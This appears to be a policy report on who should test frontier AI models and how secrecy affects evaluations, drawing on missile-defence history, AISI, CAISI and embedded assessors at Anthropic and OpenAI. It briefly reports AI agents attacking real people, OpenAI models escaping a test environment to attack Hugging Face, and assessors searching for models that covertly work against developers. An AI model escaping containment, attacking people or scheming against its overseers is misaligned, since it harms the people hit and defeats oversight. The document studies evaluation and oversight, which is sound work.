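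Those people also have to re-examine old conclusions when the system or its use changes. British Aerospace added in-flight refuelling to an aircraft that already had hot pipes near its fuel, and people concluded from 30 years of safe flights that the combination was safe. AISI made a similar mistake in July 2026, when it gave new models the internet access that had seemed acceptable with weaker ones. A safety case for an AI model should therefore list the changes that would invalidate it, such as new tools, more computing power or the removal of a safeguard. The developer should have to tell the adviser before making any of them.

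## What does secrecy do to an evaluation?

Defence laboratories keep many of their findings secret, often for good reasons. If a test shows that a certain balloon fools a missile-defence sensor, publishing the result lets an enemy know which balloon to build. AI evaluators have the same problem. The prompt AISI's staff used to get anthrax instructions from a chatbot might have worked for a terrorist too. Even a score alone can help an attacker choose which model to steal.

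Companies also share more when they trust an evaluator to keep their secrets. OpenAI showed AISI details of safeguards it had not yet released, and would probably have shown much less if its rivals could have read about them. These reasons strongly support hiding designs, test questions and working attacks, but they are weaker grounds for hiding a conclusion and rarely justify hiding that a test took place.

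Secrecy harms evaluation in three main ways. Errors last longer because few people can look for them. Outsiders found the faults in Lincoln Laboratory's intrusion data only because Lincoln had released it. Officials can quote a secret report selectively or exaggerate it, as Boris Johnson did with Porton Down's analysis of the Salisbury nerve agent. Misconduct is easier to hide because anyone who describes the evidence in public may lose a security clearance or go to prison. A long dispute over an American missile-defence test raised all these concerns, although investigators never found misconduct.

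### A faulty sensor and an "excellent" test

On 24 June 1997 the Pentagon sent an infrared sensor into space to observe a mock warhead and nine decoys. Boeing had built the sensor for a planned interceptor, which would have to pick out a real warhead before colliding with it. This first flight was an experiment and involved no collision. Afterwards TRW, the company that had grown out of Ramo-Wooldridge, ran the recorded signals through its software and reported that the software had identified the warhead.

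The sensor's detectors ran 20 to 30% hotter than intended because a cooling system failed, and a noisy power supply made the sensor detect targets that were not there. According to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002), Boeing and TRW disclosed the main problems to the project office over several months. They added in April 1998 that TRW's result rested on only about a third of the signals collected. But their main report had called the test a "success" and the sensor's performance "excellent". GAO thought the project office had enough information to understand what had happened, but it also thought these words could mislead people because they were undefined. The project office had also kept some early oral warnings to itself, so officials elsewhere in the Pentagon had less information to weigh against the praise.

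By then, TRW was facing a lawsuit from Nira Schwartz, an engineer it had fired in 1996 after she reported that a planned addition to the software did not work. To help the Justice Department decide whether to join her case, the missile-defence office asked five scientists to review the software. Two came from Lincoln Laboratory, two from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and one from the Aerospace Corporation. Officials relied on the rules governing federally funded research centres to guarantee the team's independence.

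In January 1999 the team reported that the software was well designed and worked properly, and needed only some changes. The team had used the contractors' processed data and their predictions of how each object should look to the sensor, rather than producing its own, so GAO concluded that the review could neither prove nor disprove TRW's claim. The Justice Department, which relied mainly on this review and an earlier one by a Pentagon contractor, decided in March 1999 not to join the lawsuit.

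### Postol's allegations

In May 2000 Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and critic of missile defence, wrote to the White House chief of staff. He alleged that the Pentagon and its contractors had tampered with data to hide that simple decoys could defeat the system. He later called the scientists' review fraudulent too. His main source was a draft of the review, from which a Pentagon fraud investigator had tried to remove the secrets so that Schwartz could use it at home.

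The Pentagon classified parts of Postol's letter. In June three security officials came to his office unannounced and, by his account, tried to get him to read a classified letter about the documents. He refused because he believed reading it would stop him from criticising missile defence in public. GAO's *DOD Security Classification* (2001) found that the officials had followed the rules, since the investigator had missed some of the secrets and an accidental release does not declassify them. Those rules let the missile-defence agency classify part of a complaint about its own programme.

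The censored draft also misled Postol. He argued that the scientists could not have found an oscillation in the warhead's signal, because their graphs showed none. The investigator had removed the scales from those graphs, and with them evidence in the scientists' favour, so Postol had no way to know that a larger spike covered the one he was looking for.

### Five years to answer six questions

MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory, so in 2002 it asked Edward Crawley, an aeronautics professor with a security clearance, to examine the allegations. His first draft found no evidence of misconduct and no need to investigate further. After Postol objected in detail, Crawley listed six unanswered questions and recommended a full investigation. MIT chose outside investigators with clearances, but in May 2003 the Missile Defense Agency refused to show them the documents. The agency then also classified Crawley's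 report.

A clearance was not enough because the agency could also decide who needed to see the documents. The agency argued that GAO and the FBI had already found no fraud, but MIT replied that neither had answered Crawley's questions. Canizares, Dinneen and colleagues (2006), in *Report to the Provost*, reviewed the delay for MIT and counted 33 months between the refusal and the start of a Pentagon investigation. They thought classification was partly to blame, but that the biggest obstacle was the "state secrets privilege". The government had invoked it to keep some of the same documents out of Schwartz's lawsuits, and did not want to give MIT's investigators what it had denied a court. The privilege is legally distinct from classification, but it is also a form of secrecy.

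The Pentagon finally gave the job to Brendan Godfrey, head of the Air Force's office for basic research. He interviewed nearly 50 people and read more than 160 documents before reporting in *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members* (Godfrey, 2007).

| Complaint about the review | What Godfrey found |
|---|---|
| It left out the sensor's faults | True, and the team should have discussed them |
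| It covered only 17 seconds of data | About 7 more seconds were usable; the software still chose the warhead, but its estimate for one decoy rose significantly |
| It accepted the contractors' reasons for changing their predictions | One reason was demonstrably right; the other was mostly plausible, but only new simulations could have confirmed it |
| It reported an oscillation that did not exist | The oscillation was there |
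| It praised the software too highly | One sentence was "overly generous", but the next paragraphs listed several weaknesses |

Godfrey cleared the two Lincoln scientists and the laboratory's managers of misconduct. Godfrey accepted the scientists' arguments that their report was meant for only about ten people, that those involved in the test knew about the sensor's faults, and that the sensor had still produced adequate data. But Canizares and colleagues wrote that the report's intended readers included people at the Justice Department. Its lawyers were deciding whether to join a fraud case, and it would have helped them little that the missile engineers knew about a broken cooler.

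The scientists also had a legitimate grievance, because they could not use classified evidence to defend themselves in public after the Boston Globe named them in February 2002. MIT cleared them almost five years later, on the day the Pentagon released Godfrey's report, according to MIT News' *Department of Defense report finds no basis for research misconduct charges*. Godfrey criticised the Pentagon for the excessive delay, during which memories faded and one important participant died.

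Postol did not accept the outcome. In *MIT's Missile Defense Cover-Up* (2008), an opinion article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, he accused the university of concealing fraud. He wrote that MIT's president had told a senator the inquiry report was too secret to send, without mentioning that its findings were unclassified. Godfrey and the MIT committee rejected Postol's view that investigators could have worked from public documents alone. But the Pentagon published Crawley's summary in 2007 as an appendix to Godfrey's report, so it could probably have released a version of the summary in 2003. That supports a complaint about unnecessary secrecy, which is less serious than Postol's accusation of concealing fraud.

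Nobody has shown that the review was fraudulent, and none of these investigations settled whether the interceptor could reliably tell warheads from decoys. But Godfrey found that officials and contractors had made overly broad claims about what the 1997 test demonstrated. He also quoted the missile-defence agency's director, who wrote in 1998 that the review's scope was narrow and meant "to provide confidence" to the programme manager. An honest team could do such a review and still leave out what an outsider would most want to know.

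### The death of Ronald Maddison

At Porton Down, now a Dstl site, secrecy delayed accountability for half a century. On 6 May 1953, scientists dripped 200 milligrams of the nerve agent sarin onto cloth on the arm of Ronald Maddison, a 20-year-old RAF mechanic who had volunteered for an experiment. He died that day. Nine days earlier, another volunteer had fallen into a coma after receiving 300 milligrams, and the scientists had responded by reducing the dose.

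The coroner held the inquest in private on grounds of national security and recorded death by misadventure. Police did not open an investigation into Porton Down's human experiments until 1999. They interviewed more than 700 former servicemen and relatives, but prosecutors brought no charges. In 2004 the jury at a second inquest found that Maddison had been unlawfully killed. Britain had real secrets to protect in 1953, but the coroner could have asked in public, without revealing how to make sarin, why the experiments continued after the coma.

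### The stop on CAISSI's reports

CAISI, the American AI institute, used to publish its test results regularly. In November 2025, for example, it evaluated a Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on hacking, software, science and mathematics. On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the institute to pause its public reports while they carried out the president's new order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the Journal's report, which relied on unnamed sources. The stated reason was concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyber-attacks or make biological weapons. The institute would go on testing models for the government.

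A rivalry inside the administration may also have played a part. Gizmodo reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the institute already did, and that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who had gained from the order, was among those who told the institute to stop publishing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted that a month earlier the Commerce Department had removed a web page section about the institute's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. The department gave no explanation, and security is a poor reason for the removal because an attacker learns almost nothing from knowing that an agreement exists.

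Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, welcomed the National Security Agency's role in testing but asked the White House to let the institute publish "to the extent possible", because researchers and companies build on its findings. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department in August to justify the stop. He also complained that the institute no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration's own AI plan had told the institute to study those subjects and publish "as appropriate", and hackers would have little use for such findings.

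The stop was not complete. On 23 July the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report on a new Chinese model. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, against 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, which used 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average.

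Publishing quickly made sense because Kimi K3's developer planned to let anyone download the model within days. The report's text gives results for American models only as averages, without naming the models. In late 2024 the same two institutes had published evaluations of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by name. Readers could now learn from the American government how a Chinese model performed, but not which American model was the most dangerous. The report's figures for Kimi K3 may be accurate, but the choice of what to publish makes American industry look better.

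### What AISI publishes and holds back

AISI is much more open. It has published hacking results for named models, including Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, within weeks of their announcement. It also disclosed that agents it was testing had attacked real people, and in October published a study of why Mythos 5 had done so. Its free tools include Transect, which helps other evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the full record.

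The gaps in what AISI publishes are mostly in biology and chemistry. In its list of publications for 2026, every evaluation with a named model in its title is about hacking or unsanctioned behaviour. None is about chemical or biological weapons, although the institute tests for both. This may well be deliberate, and it would be sensible, because a company can repair its network after reading that a model is good at hacking, while a report that a model is good at designing pathogens would help terrorists more than hospitals. But AISI does not publish a list of what it withholds, so outsiders can't be sure what is missing.

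The AI Security Institute (AISI) releases some results late and in combined form. In July 2026 it compared open-weight and closed models on hacking, partly using internal tests from 2025. It found the best open models had trailed the closed ones by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and by 4 to 7 months in its newest tests. A minister deciding how long the country has to prepare needs that trend more than the score of any one model. Other results may never be published, and only a leak revealed the early test of Gemini Ultra.

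A public register would easily fix much of this. AISI could list every model it tests, the dates, the subjects covered and the kind of access it had, and mark which results it is keeping secret. If a company objected to revealing an unreleased model, AISI could delay the entry until the model's release. Readers would then know when AISI had tested a model for biological dangers and withheld the results, and Parliament could ask why.

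### Ways to combine secrecy with outside review

The simplest compromise is a public report with a secret annex. In June 2003 GAO gave Congress a classified report on whether the Missile Defense Agency was following 50 recommendations from the Pentagon test office. The public version, GAO's *Missile Defense*, came out in 2004 and revealed that the agency would not complete many of the recommended improvements to flight testing before it began to field the system that September. The public could learn this without being told how to defeat an interceptor. An AI institute could likewise publish how it tested a model and how dangerous the model seemed, and put successful prompts and working attacks in an annex for the developer and the security agencies.

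The evaluator should write the public part, because the contractors called their own sensor "excellent". Companies that let in outside assessors often keep the right to redact the assessors' reports, which creates a similar risk. Redactions should be visible, and the evaluator should check that what remains still makes sense, because a graph without its scales can mislead a careful reader more than a missing graph.

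Outsiders with security clearances can check the annex. Godfrey's adviser, Norman Augustine, once asked without warning to see the secret files in a Lincoln scientist's desk and in the laboratory's vault, and staff opened both immediately. But Augustine had run Lockheed Martin and served on MIT's governing body. He disclosed his past connections with organisations in the case, and noted that almost anyone who understands missile defence has worked in it, since the field has only one customer. AI has more customers but the same shortage of experts without ties. A panel of several people would help, and Godfrey and the MIT committee both recommended more than one reviewer in complicated cases. The law should also settle the panel's access in advance. Otherwise the organisation under review can refuse to open its files, as the Missile Defense Agency did in 2003.

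Legislators can also receive secret findings. The Pentagon test office already reports to Congress, and Britain has an Intelligence and Security Committee of MPs and peers who see classified material and publish reports with the secrets replaced by asterisks. AISI could report to it if the committee hired people who understand AI. But the prime minister influences when the committee's reports appear. The committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russia in October 2019, and the public did not see it until July 2020, after a general election.

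A fixed deadline would make that kind of delay harder. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Since 2025 it has also announced within about a week that it has found a flaw, naming the product and the deadline but not describing the flaw. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre have studied how to adapt this kind of disclosure to AI safeguards. An AI institute should normally wait no more than about 90 days, because a model may be out of date within a year. It also has to set the date at the start. Officials described the American stop in June as a pause but gave no end date, and it was still in force five months later.

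Finally, an evaluator can publish its methods without the dangerous details. The Kimi K3 report gives the number of attempts, the limit on the model's output and the defences missing from the simulated network, but no working attack. One of its two tests was a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, so other researchers can run it and check the score. An institute that relies on secret tests could also run a public one for the same reason. This works less well in biology, where describing the method may teach someone how to do harm, so cleared reviewers would have to do more of the checking.

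## Should a defence body, a civil institute or an outside auditor do the testing?

The best reason to let a defence laboratory test AI models is that its staff have secret knowledge. When a chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent, someone has to judge whether the instructions would work, and few people outside places like Porton Down can do that. But a defence laboratory may be unable to publish its findings, and it has no particular skill in judging whether a model treats job applicants fairly. A government could also use a civil institute, a non-profit under a long public contract, or outside auditors, some of whom now work inside AI companies.

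### What Dstl adds to AISI

In Britain, a civil institute already works with a defence laboratory. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that AISI's scientists work closely with Dstl to assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities of advanced AI", meaning abilities useful for weapons as well as for medicine or industry.

Kyle did not explain how the two bodies divide the work, but Dstl could contribute expertise and secure facilities. A recipe can look right and still fail at one difficult step, and a defence chemist is likely to know which step defeats amateurs. Dstl can therefore judge whether a model helps with that step or only repeats a textbook. It also has secure buildings and computers, which small evaluators find hard to match. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, though METR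 believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

American security agencies have a larger role, since the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the government's early-access scheme covers. The NSA protects secret networks and breaks into foreign ones, so it knows what a serious attack requires. But it might want to use a model that is good at hacking, which would give it a reason to keep quiet about flaws it could exploit. Outsiders would struggle to find out whether it had kept quiet, because the scheme's tests are classified.

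### The dispute over AISI's new name

The Dstl partnership drew criticism as soon as the government announced it, along with AISI's change of name, in February 2025. Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry. She saw the partnership as a sign that Britain was turning towards using AI in defence. She welcomed the possibility that AISI would investigate the dangers, such as enemies extracting secret data from a model trained on it. But she warned that superficial checks in the name of security could give AI systems "a clean chit before they are ready". She also wanted evaluation kept separate from partnerships with industry.

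The announcement gave her some reason to worry. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced AISI's new remit alongside an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services. A different unit had made that agreement, but the same ministers were now responsible for both testing Anthropic's models and promoting them.

Other critics worried more about what a security institute would ignore. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* interpreted the change as an end to AISI's work on bias and free speech. Kyle replied that this work had never been central to AISI and that his department handled it through its AI assurance programme and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination.

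The first part of this reply is hard to reconcile with AISI's founding paper, which listed bias among the things to test. The second part is more reasonable, since a pathogen specialist is the wrong person to examine a recruitment tool. But supporting new fairness tools is different from testing frontier models for unfairness. Andy Burnham also broke up Kyle's old department in July 2026.

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) call for police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose models until an independent national body has gathered adequate evidence. They argue that older methods cannot measure accuracy or bias in the open-ended work these models do. An older police program might give each offender a risk score, and researchers could compare its error rates for different ethnic groups. A general-purpose model that summarises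 a witness statement produces prose, which can mislead by omitting a detail even if every sentence is true.

Workers and consumers face similar risks when an employer uses a model to rank its staff or a patient asks one about a medicine. Dstl has no special knowledge of these subjects, so putting it in charge of AI testing would probably widen the gap.

### The civil institute's record and its critics

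AISI has achieved a lot without being a defence body. By August 2026 it had evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and CEPA reports that all were gone by the release.

A civil institute can also work with countries that would never get access to a defence laboratory's files. The international network of AI safety institutes has published three joint tests since November 2024. Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for a 2025 test of AI agents, and they are named on the final report. The network also disclosed that its automatic marking was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, which speakers of those languages need to know and could not have learned from a secret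 report.

AISI's critics mostly accept that its work is good but question how much depends on it. CEPA points out that AISI does not cover every risk, and Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, doubts that any single evaluator could set global standards.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should rely less on early access to models, because the White House interrupted that access so easily. They propose that AISI help define what a competent private evaluator must be able to do, so that Britain's national accreditation body can certify firms. AISI is well suited to this because it runs difficult tests itself and can recognise a poor one. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI to support the growth of the British assurance industry, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. That would give AISI the same problem as FFI, because it would be judging work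 it had helped to promote.

### A non-profit on a long public contract

Mingyan Liu would bring in existing centres such as Lincoln Laboratory. The defence record suggests that a government could also sponsor a new non-profit for AI alone, as the Air Force did for missiles and space with the Aerospace Corporation, which has lasted more than sixty years. A contract of about five years could let the non-profit pay more than the civil service does and bar it from taking AI companies' money. Its staff could then spend a decade learning to design tests, with less fear that a new minister would change their jobs.

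*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors", which would supervise the people who test models but would not need to test any itself. It is modelled on the board that Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to supervise the accountants who audit listed companies. The non-profit could take away an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards.

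A contracted testing centre would still have to ask OpenAI and Anthropic for their models, just as AISI does, because its contract with the government would not oblige the companies to grant access.

It would also depend on its sponsor. The scientists who reviewed TRW's missile-defence software came from three federally funded centres, and they answered the narrow question the Pentagon gave them without discussing the sensor's faults. Funding could be a problem too. In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, seven times CAISSI's yearly budget. The US government would have to spend far more than it does now to sponsor a centre of similar strength.

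### The case for outside auditors

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, to examine whole companies as well as individual models. The auditors would use non-public information to check a company's claims about safety and security. They would look at how well the company protects its models from theft, how it uses them internally and how its managers make safety decisions. The proposal also covers social harms such as addiction to AI, which a security institute might leave out.

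Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, based on how much the auditor has to take on trust. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as the minimum for all frontier developers. They consider level 2, where the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's statements, a realistic near-term goal for the leading companies. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. Because an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4, even a good audit currently works only if the company is fairly honest.

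Auditors who depend on the companies for their fees may also go easy on them, as QinetiQ did on the Nimrod project team. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three evaluators that could gain from more auditing, so others should decide who gets accredited, even though these co-authors know the work better than most people.

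Some auditors now want to work inside the companies as embedded assessors. Their best argument comes from an incident in summer 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. The same objection applies to AISI's pre-deployment evaluations, since a tester who arrives two weeks before release cannot prevent an accident during training and may learn little about how closely the company watches its own models.

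### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work in the company with access like an employee's, and a six-person team from METR began in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave them workspace and company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the evaluators' conclusions but can require them to redact some sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out what it expects of evaluators, including that they hold no shares in the company.

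Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the company's arrangement with METR to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The objection is fair, because a bank supervisor's power comes from the law and the bank cannot remove the supervisor. Gyges also considers METR too small and too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it shares a building with some of them.

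METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic show no sign that those ties have softened its judgement. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from models that automate research. On 20 October METR reviewed Anthropic's later argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

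That review appeared five days after Anthropic announced the new access, so the access probably contributed little to it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a better example of what deep access can produce. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review published the same day, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

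Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. This is plausible, but almost any good evidence about how a company speeds up its research would also help its rivals, so the same reason could justify withholding most of the evidence that matters. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing but have to trust METR's account of what that evidence shows. That account is harder to trust because METR admitted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

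### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access" in September. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), the company then published its principles for assessors, which included time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. The table gives their tasks and the main terms they have disclosed.

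| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six staff spend four months looking for models that covertly work against their developers | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on rewards | Publishes its own findings; OpenAI can redact confidential information |
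| Transluce | Spends six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Controls its report, but cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyses the internal workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish some findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides the computing power and devices, and approves the staff who take part. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. It will also give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This committee is supposed to be independent of OpenAI's managers, but the full findings would go only to people within the OpenAI organisation.

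Apollo Research's staff can talk to OpenAI employees whom the company has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. The terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), bar Apollo's staff from publishing what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, though they can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. These rules protect OpenAI from gossip, but an employee with a serious worry may be reluctant to raise it if the company will hear about the conversation first.

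In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz seems right that the pilots are worthwhile but fall short of Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work for OpenAI. That role is better described as technical help, so that nobody counts it as an independent check.

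### Four questions about control

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for comparing these arrangements. *Power* covers who decides what to test and who controls the computers, data, money and models the test needs. *Access* covers the terms on which evaluators can use them. *Adequacy* means that the test is rigorous enough and suits the setting where people will use the model. *Independence* is the ability to choose a test, run it, publish the result and continue without anyone else's approval.

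Adan and colleagues developed the framework by studying twelve African evaluation projects and the international network's joint tests. African researchers who designed a test but depended on others' computers or models never had more than partial independence. The two projects with high independence, in Uganda and South Africa, controlled both their computers and their models. Twelve cases are few, and Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between control and independence is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run a test as part of independence. The entries below are judgements based on the arrangements as they stood in late 2026, except for the contracted non-profit, which is hypothetical.

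| Arrangement | Power | Access | Adequacy | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence or intelligence body | Designs its own tests and has secure laboratories | Through a civil institute in Britain; through the White House's framework in the US | Strong on weapons and hacking; weak on social harms | Strong from companies; weak from ministers and military users |
| Civil institute such as AISI | Designs its own tests; companies control the closed models | By voluntary agreement | Strong on dangerous abilities; sees little of training | Publishes by custom; depends on ministers and on companies' goodwill |
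| Contracted non-profit | Sponsor agrees the tasks; could own its computers | Whatever its sponsor can obtain | Could become strong with time | Strong from companies; weak from the sponsor |
| Embedded assessor | Chooses its methods within an agreed scope; company supplies the models and equipment | Deepest, but the company can end it | Strong on training and internal use; lacks secret knowledge of threats | Can publish criticism, with redactions |

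Adan and colleagues count a resource as the evaluator's own only if a provider cannot withdraw it at will. By that standard, neither AISI nor METR has power over the closed models it tests. Nor would a contracted non-profit, unless its sponsor passed a law, and even Dstl would need to ask companies for access. Changing who does the testing will therefore achieve less than many proposals assume if companies can still withdraw that access.

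The framework leaves out legal protection for auditors, and it does not measure whether anyone acts on a report. Dstl and the NSA look better if you add that measure, because their findings go to people who can act on them.

### Which combinations would help?

AISI and Dstl already complement each other well. AISI should lead the testing and write the public report, while Dstl judges the parts that need secret knowledge of weapons. They should agree before each test that Dstl can withhold a recipe or method but cannot stop AISI from announcing that a model is dangerous. Without this agreement, working with Dstl could make AISI more secretive.

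Embedded assessors and a public institute could also make up for each other's limits. METR sees training and internal use, which AISI mostly does not, but readers of its reports cannot check the evidence that Anthropic redacts. If METR could give its full report to a public institute, officials could examine the evidence, repeat some of the tests and state publicly whether they agreed. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving some regulators unredacted audits. Companies might share less with an assessor who reports to the state, so any agreement to share reports should limit what officials can do with commercial secrets. American companies would also need some assurance that their government would not object to AISI receiving the report. In the United States the report could go to CAISI, which would need more staff to read it properly.

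Adding evaluators helps much less if they all use the same evidence. Suppose two evaluators each have a 30% chance of missing a fault. If they work from separate evidence and make unrelated mistakes, the chance that both miss it is 9%. If both rely on the same misleading file from the company, that chance could stay close to 30%. AISI should therefore run its own tests even when METR's report looks convincing.

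A contracted non-profit could supply the long-serving test designers and secure computers that small evaluators lack. A government could also pay embedded assessors through it, so that they wouldn't need company fees or donations. Such a non-profit would be most useful in the United States, where officials know how to write these contracts and CAISI is small.

None of these combinations deals properly with fairness, employment or consumer harm. Regulators that already handle discrimination and unsafe products are better suited to these issues than Dstl, but few can test a frontier model. AISI could lend them its software and engineers while leaving them to decide what counts as unfair treatment.

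## What could a small country such as Norway build?

Simula's *State of AI in Norway* (2026) reported that 67% of Norwegian workers use AI at work, but Norway produces very little AI, and the frontier models come from abroad. A Norwegian institute would have fewer specialists to hire than AISI and even less influence over developers, because an AI company could lose a market of about 5.6 million people with little effect on its business.

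Sværen and two colleagues at the consultancy Accenture write in *KI-Norge trenger mer enn gode ambisjoner* (2026) that Norway can't realistically become independent of foreign technology. They want the government to find out which public services depend on a single model, and whether those services would keep running if the supplier cut access. Accenture sells help with such problems, but the question is a good one. Even AISI lost access to new models in September 2026 because of a White House request.

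### Do testers have to build models?

In early 2026, Tellef Raabe and Aksel Sterri of the Norwegian Computing Center, a research institute, argued in the business newspaper Dagens Næringsliv for a national AI safety agency that would test the large language models Norway increasingly relies on. Thaulow and Gulla, two leaders of NorwAI, an AI research centre at the university NTNU, replied in the same newspaper with *Norway Shouldn’t Just Test AI Models*. They agreed that Norway needed to test models but thought it also had to build them.

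They argued that to understand how and why a model fails, people must have trained models themselves and chosen the data and design. They compared a tester who has never built a model to a food critic who has never been in a kitchen. They also expected specialised models to matter more than general ones such as ChatGPT. NorwAI is developing health models with Helse Midt-Norge, a regional health authority whose doctors help set the safety requirements and test data from the start. A general safety agency, they wrote, could not by itself judge a model for Norwegian patient records.

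The record of existing evaluators seems to contradict the first argument. AISI builds no frontier models, yet it found dangerous weaknesses in GPT-5 before its release. METR builds none either, and it showed that Anthropic's risk report had understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. But AISI hired many of its staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where they had learned how developers train models. An institute apparently needs some staff who have built models, but hiring them is much cheaper than building a frontier model.

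Building a system also gives its tester a stake in the result. FFI's missile scientists know what defeats a seeker, but they want their own seeker to do well. If the developers of a hospital model also design its safety tests, they are in roughly the position of BAE when it wrote the Nimrod's safety case. Doctors should help write the tests, but somebody outside the project should keep some of the questions hidden from the developers. Thaulow and Gulla also had an interest in their conclusion, since they asked for more money for research centres like their own.

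Their point about specialised models holds for hospitals but not for much of national security. Norway can choose which model summarises its patient records, but a foreign criminal attacking a Norwegian power company will probably want the best general model available. Norway therefore needs people who understand frontier models, even if no Norwegian office ever buys one.

### Simula's tests of 21 models

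Norway already has a group that tests models without selling them. In February 2026 Simula, a state-owned research institute in Oslo, founded the Centre for AI Security and Safety, with an official opening planned for April. According to Simula (2026), Leon Moonen leads the work on deliberate attacks and Michael Riegler leads the work on unintended harm. Simula's chief executive, Lillian Røstad, wants the centre to be an independent adviser to the authorities on national security.

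The centre's testing tool, SimpleAudit, addresses the lack of standard tests for many uses of AI in the languages of small countries. Simula's *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist* gives the example of a local authority choosing between two models to answer residents' questions. SimpleAudit compares the models with each other on realistic cases. The tool is free and runs on the user's own computers, so a hospital can test a system without sending patient data to anyone.

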